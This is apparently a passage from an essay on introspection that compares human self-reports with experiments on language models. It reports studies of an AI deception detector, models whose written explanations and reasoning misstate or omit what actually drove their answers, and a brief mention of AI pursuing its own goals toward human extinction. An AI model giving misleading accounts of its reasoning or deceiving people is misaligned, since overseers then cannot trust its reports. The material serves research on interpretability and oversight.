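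Even a prompt, neutral question may not produce an accurate report. In 1998, Siegler and Elsbeth Stern studied 31 German second-graders solving problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Adding and subtracting the same number leaves the first number unchanged, so children could answer without calculating. Those who did all the arithmetic usually took at least eight seconds, while those using the shortcut answered within four. After each problem, the researchers asked how the child had solved it. Almost 90% of the children began answering within four seconds while still saying that they had added and then subtracted. Most of them described the shortcut correctly within the next few problems.

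Some children may not have mentioned the shortcut because they thought it was cheating or didn't know how to describe it. But many probably described the method they had been using until then. Nisbett and Wilson would expect such plausible but outdated answers. The children were wrong about operations they had performed only seconds earlier, so the delay can't explain every inaccurate report. Ericsson and Simon could reply that the children had never consciously thought of the shortcut at that stage and so had no thought to report. That reply defends their theory, but it also means that we can't tell from a sincere answer whether the person remembered or guessed.

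### Whether an observer could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, whether people explain their own judgements better than an outsider could. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had tried this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file made the same estimates from a brief description.

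The women were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 between the reported and actual effects. But the observers did just as well, at 0.98. For the other ratings, the women's correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers were about equally inaccurate. The women's reports correlated strongly with the observers' guesses (0.77 to 0.99). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people.

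Critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis found clear evidence that the women did have access to what had influenced them. Each correlation was calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each factor the researchers varied, so a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90.

Averaging also hides the knowledge that only the women could have. Suppose half of them like the applicant more for spilling her coffee, because it makes her seem human, and the other half like her less by the same amount. Each woman correctly reports the effect on her. The average effect and the average report are both zero, so an observer who guesses that spilled coffee makes no difference predicts the average effect perfectly. To find out whether people know more about themselves than others do, researchers have to compare each person's report with her own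 decisions.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) compared people's reports of how they made choices with the choices themselves. In the first two studies, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. In the third, people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them and how they had combined the features. The researchers inferred both from the choices. Each study's analysis included between 235 and 251 people.

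The standard model gives each feature a weight, multiplies a home's score on each feature by that weight, and adds up the results:

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Suppose a woman choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.2, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen has a value of 0.64. One that scores 0.3 and 0.9 has a value of about 0.41, so she should choose the first. Many people use a simpler method. If she weighted the two features equally, she would choose the second home, because its scores add up to 1.2, against 1.0 for the first. She might also look at only one feature, or consider which home is better on each feature but not by how much. Given enough of a person's choices, a computer can estimate which weights and method fit that person best.

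The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights that fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report. Excluding everyone who had used only one feature lowered the correlations slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People reported their method less accurately. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three simplifications, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

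Morris and colleagues then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, clearly lower than those of the people who had made the choices. This is much better evidence that people have special self-knowledge than Nisbett and Bellows's experiment was that they lack it. Decision scientists had expected the choosers to do worse. The researchers asked 147 of them to predict the choosers' correlation for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

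The people choosing may have had other advantages. They may have already known that they hate small homes, or decided after a few choices always to take the bigger one and then remembered that decision. Morris and colleagues found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against the idea that they relied on knowledge from past choices. Remembering a rule they had deliberately followed would also be a good way of knowing what made the difference.

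The conditions favoured accurate reports, though, because the features appeared in a table and the instructions told people from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The experiment also didn't test whether position on the screen affected choices among four identical homes. Someone could report her weights for size and traffic very accurately and still not notice that she tends to prefer whatever she looked at last.

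Farber (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in a student thesis on food. The 471 participants each made 27 choices between foods with nine features and then ranked the features. Only 12.9% put first the feature that seemed to have influenced them most, hardly more than the 11% expected by chance. But 27 choices are probably too few to estimate how much each of nine features influenced one person. Morris and colleagues used 100, based on simulations of how many they would need. The participants' rankings may therefore have been more accurate than Farber's estimates.

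In the study by Morris and colleagues, people's accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. So the woman's confidence that she knows why she took the bus is weak evidence that she does. It would be more useful to know whether she was attending to the time when she decided, and whether anything less obvious could have influenced her.

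An investigator could test her in the same way by offering her a hundred trips that varied in distance, fare, weather and closing time, and comparing her choices with what she said about them. The weight of each factor would be inferred entirely from her behaviour, as the neighbour's attributions are, so a close match would show that she knew the pattern in her own decisions. It wouldn't show how her brain produced the pattern, or why she took the bus on one particular afternoon, when she may have got on just because it was there.

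## Language models whose explanations can be compared with their computation

Nobody can trace through the woman's brain how she decided to take the bus, so investigators have to test her explanation against her other choices. But a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can explain in ordinary sentences how it reached an answer, and researchers can record the numbers it computed on the way. They can also change some of those numbers and see what happens to the explanation. As Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, psychologists can't set a particular representation in someone's head and then ask about it. They can influence representations only through what the person sees or hears.

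People also predict language models much as the neighbour predicts the woman. A programmer may conclude that a model "thinks" she is using a different software tool, and correct the model in her next message. This often works, so language models raise the question of what makes such an attribution true, as well as how accurate self-reports are.

### Gemini, Qwen and the President

Angelou (2024) argued in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* that the intentional stance is the best available tool for predicting language models' behavior. The design stance works for most software because programmers wrote the steps the software follows. Developers train a language model to do a task instead of writing the steps, and knowing that the model consists of network layers hardly helps anyone get a useful answer from it.

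The impression that a model has a mind is much weaker evidence than successful prediction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this impression to seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so we tend to assume that any fluent text comes from a thinker. People credited even ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, with understanding.

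Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, had difficulty applying Dennett's criterion to models. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they wanted clear examples of a model deliberately deceiving someone, and identifying these requires knowing what the model believes.

In one test, researchers told Google's model Gemini in an opening instruction that it was Qwen, a competing Chinese model. Gemini then kept answering as Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to make it stop without strong contrary evidence or something close to a trick. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They concluded that the first instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its false answers weren't lies.

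Another test cast Gemini as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach. When the President asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini said they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When the researchers told it to stop roleplaying, it almost always did. It may have been writing fiction the whole time, in which case it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

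One could respond by attributing beliefs to Gemini only within a single conversation. But then there is much less behaviour to interpret. McCarthy compares attributing beliefs to breaking a code, and a conversation of a few lines is like a very short coded message.

Smith and colleagues give two further reasons why attribution is harder for models. The first is that we can usually guess what an animal wants, which lets us infer its beliefs from what it does, but nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything. The second reason is that a chatbot only produces text, so we can't compare what it says with what it does. That comparison lets us separate the woman's belief from her opinion when she says one closing time but acts on another. A model that edits files and runs programs provides more evidence than a chatbot.

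A reader of Angelou's essay objected that the intentional stance stops working where models still have "shocking gaps", such as stating invented facts with confidence. We can keep the stance and learn what mistakes models typically make, as psychologists did for people's reasoning with the Linda problem. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) also starts from Dennett's criterion, but expects many people to object that it makes agency depend too much on the observer. He asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent.

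### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, raised a different problem in an online discussion of Dennett's view. Some people argue that advanced AI systems might pursue their own goals and cause human extinction, which is a prediction about circumstances nobody has observed. Shah asked why we should expect the intentional stance to predict a system's behaviour in such circumstances if calling the system an agent means only that the stance has predicted its behaviour so far. He thought we would need other evidence, such as how the system works inside, how earlier systems developed, or what kinds of behaviour training tends to produce.

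One reply was that we could count something as an agent only if the intentional stance also predicts its behavior in new situations. Dennett would probably agree, since what impressed him about the mouse was that it should take a fifth step when the bar moves. But this only changes the definition of an agent. We would still have to find out whether a given system meets it, which, even according to the reply, requires further assumptions about how the system works.

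We can usually predict what people will do without knowing the mechanism. The neighbour has never seen the woman in a fire, but many other people have been in fires, and their brains are much like hers. For a new model, there may be no similar systems whose behaviour we have already observed. Gemini's behaviour under one opening instruction was a poor guide to its behaviour under another, even though the two situations differed by only a few sentences. Shah's objection means that a good record of predictions can't replace knowledge of the mechanism when the next case is very different, though it doesn't refute Dennett's account of what beliefs are.

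### Adding 36 and 59

When the language model Claude writes out its reasoning, the steps may be the ones it took, or they may be a plausible argument for an answer it had already reached. Anthropic, which develops Claude, raised this question in 2025 when it published traces of the model's computation. Its researchers had broken the activity of one version, Claude 3.5 Haiku, into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then worked out which features influenced others.

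For 36 + 59, they found two pathways running in parallel:

- One dealt with rough size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other dealt with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Of the numbers close to 92, only 95 ends in 5, and that was the model's answer.

The researchers also tested whether these features had the effects they appeared to have. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also appeared in text that didn't ask for a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model had to supply the year. The journal started in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

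They then asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word and, after it answered correctly, asked how it got the result. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But a trace of that answer showed the same two pathways as before. The explanation has the right numbers and describes a valid way to add them, but the model used different operations and ran them in parallel, not in sequence.

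According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its connections until its answers were correct. Its explanation therefore need not match how it adds. Unlike Ryle's farmer, who made the path he strolls along, the model described a method that other people had worked out.

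The traces are simplified and capture only part of what happens in the model. But at least one other model also adds in an unusual way. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers.

Models' written reasoning also often omits what influenced their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the question. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning included them in only a minority of cases. The shoppers similarly never mentioned the position of the stockings, but the models' hints were in the text they had just processed.

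### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's reports ever depend on its internal states. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, when someone asked it about a word such as "bread". He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that stood for bread. He could add this pattern to the model's activations while it was doing something else.

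The procedure had four steps:

1. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials.
2. Add the pattern for one of fifty words, or add nothing.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Count a success only if the model reports detecting something before it mentions the concept, and then identifies the concept correctly.

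The order in the fourth step matters because planting a concept also makes a model talk about it. A model could infer from its repeated mentions of bread that the concept had been planted, much as Ryle thought people learn about themselves from what they say.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials where he had planted nothing. To check whether the patterns simply made the model more likely to answer yes, he also planted them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and it didn't answer yes any more often. The model detected random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were planted at a greater strength.

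The visible text was the same whether or not Lindsey had planted a concept, so the successful reports must have depended on something inside the model. But the model sometimes added that a thought felt intense or stood out unnaturally, and Lindsey warned that it may have made up such details.

Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he planted the pattern for bread before the forced word, the model more often said it had intended the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Planting the pattern afterwards had no similar effect, so the model's answer about its intention depended on its earlier internal state.

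### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large models with downloadable weights, Qwen and Llama. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). When a concept was injected, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. The highest figures for Llama were 32% and 13%.

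The wrong guesses had little to do with the concept the researchers had planted. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". Wrong guesses came about twelve words into the answer, while correct ones often came much later. When the researchers stopped adding the pattern just before Qwen began to answer, it still detected something unusual about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept far less. This suggests that Qwen first detected that something was unusual, and named the concept correctly only when the planted pattern kept steering its words toward that concept.

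Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, with real detection followed by a made-up story about what was detected. Their controls also show that such results can easily mislead. At one setting, Qwen generated claims to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and statements agreeing that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It generated reports of injected thoughts more often than either, but at many other layers it generated reports that *another* model had received one just as often.

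Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of the process by which a model answers a question about injected thoughts. One set of features normally promotes the answer "no". An injected concept activates other features that suppress the first set, allowing a "yes". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also identifies components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change.

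### Noticing that something is odd

A model might detect a planted concept without being able to tell that anyone had altered its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a condition in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a topic. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to their activations. Their reports seemed to depend on whether something was odd, regardless of the source.

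Singh and colleagues add that even perfect detection wouldn't prove that a model represents its own states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside it passed a threshold. Their criticism targets the idea of a dedicated mechanism for inspecting internal states, like the one Nichols and Stich proposed for people. They accept that a model would more easily count as introspecting under a view like Carruthers's, where a system infers its own states.

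Ferrara found no ability to report such changes in smaller models. He altered the activations of eight models and asked whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 50.07% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet a simple classifier detected the intervention from the activations of two of the models with 75% and 96% accuracy, so information about the change was present. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it after an intervention. Similarly, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a planted "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour, but the model hardly ever reported it more often than in matched controls.

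Introspection tests can also require less of a model than they seem to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. At the best setting, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. But a simple classifier could find the altered sentence 37% of the time in the same network before any training, so the change left a trace that was easy to detect. A model that can detect this trace may still be unable to report how it carries out a task such as adding 36 and 59.

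### Why people may be different

The addition case shows that a system can give a fluent explanation that uses the right concepts without having followed the steps it describes. It doesn't show that people do the same. The model got its explanation from text people had written, whereas children learn to carry by doing it, and response times have confirmed some of their reports about how they do sums. The model also had to answer in one word, so it had written down no intermediate results to look back at, but a person who adds the ones first may remember getting 15.

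The experiments with planted concepts don't transfer directly to people either. A planted concept is inserted from outside and is unrelated to the model's other processing, unlike the woman's thought about the closing time, which came from looking at a clock and fitted her other thoughts. Even if people could detect a planted concept, they might do so by a process they don't use to know their ordinary thoughts. The failures of small models also aren't evidence against human introspection, because people's brains may have connections between thinking and speaking that those models lack. Lederman and Mahowald therefore offer their results as a "how possible" account of introspection, which describes one way a system could correctly detect that something is going on inside it and still be wrong about what it is.
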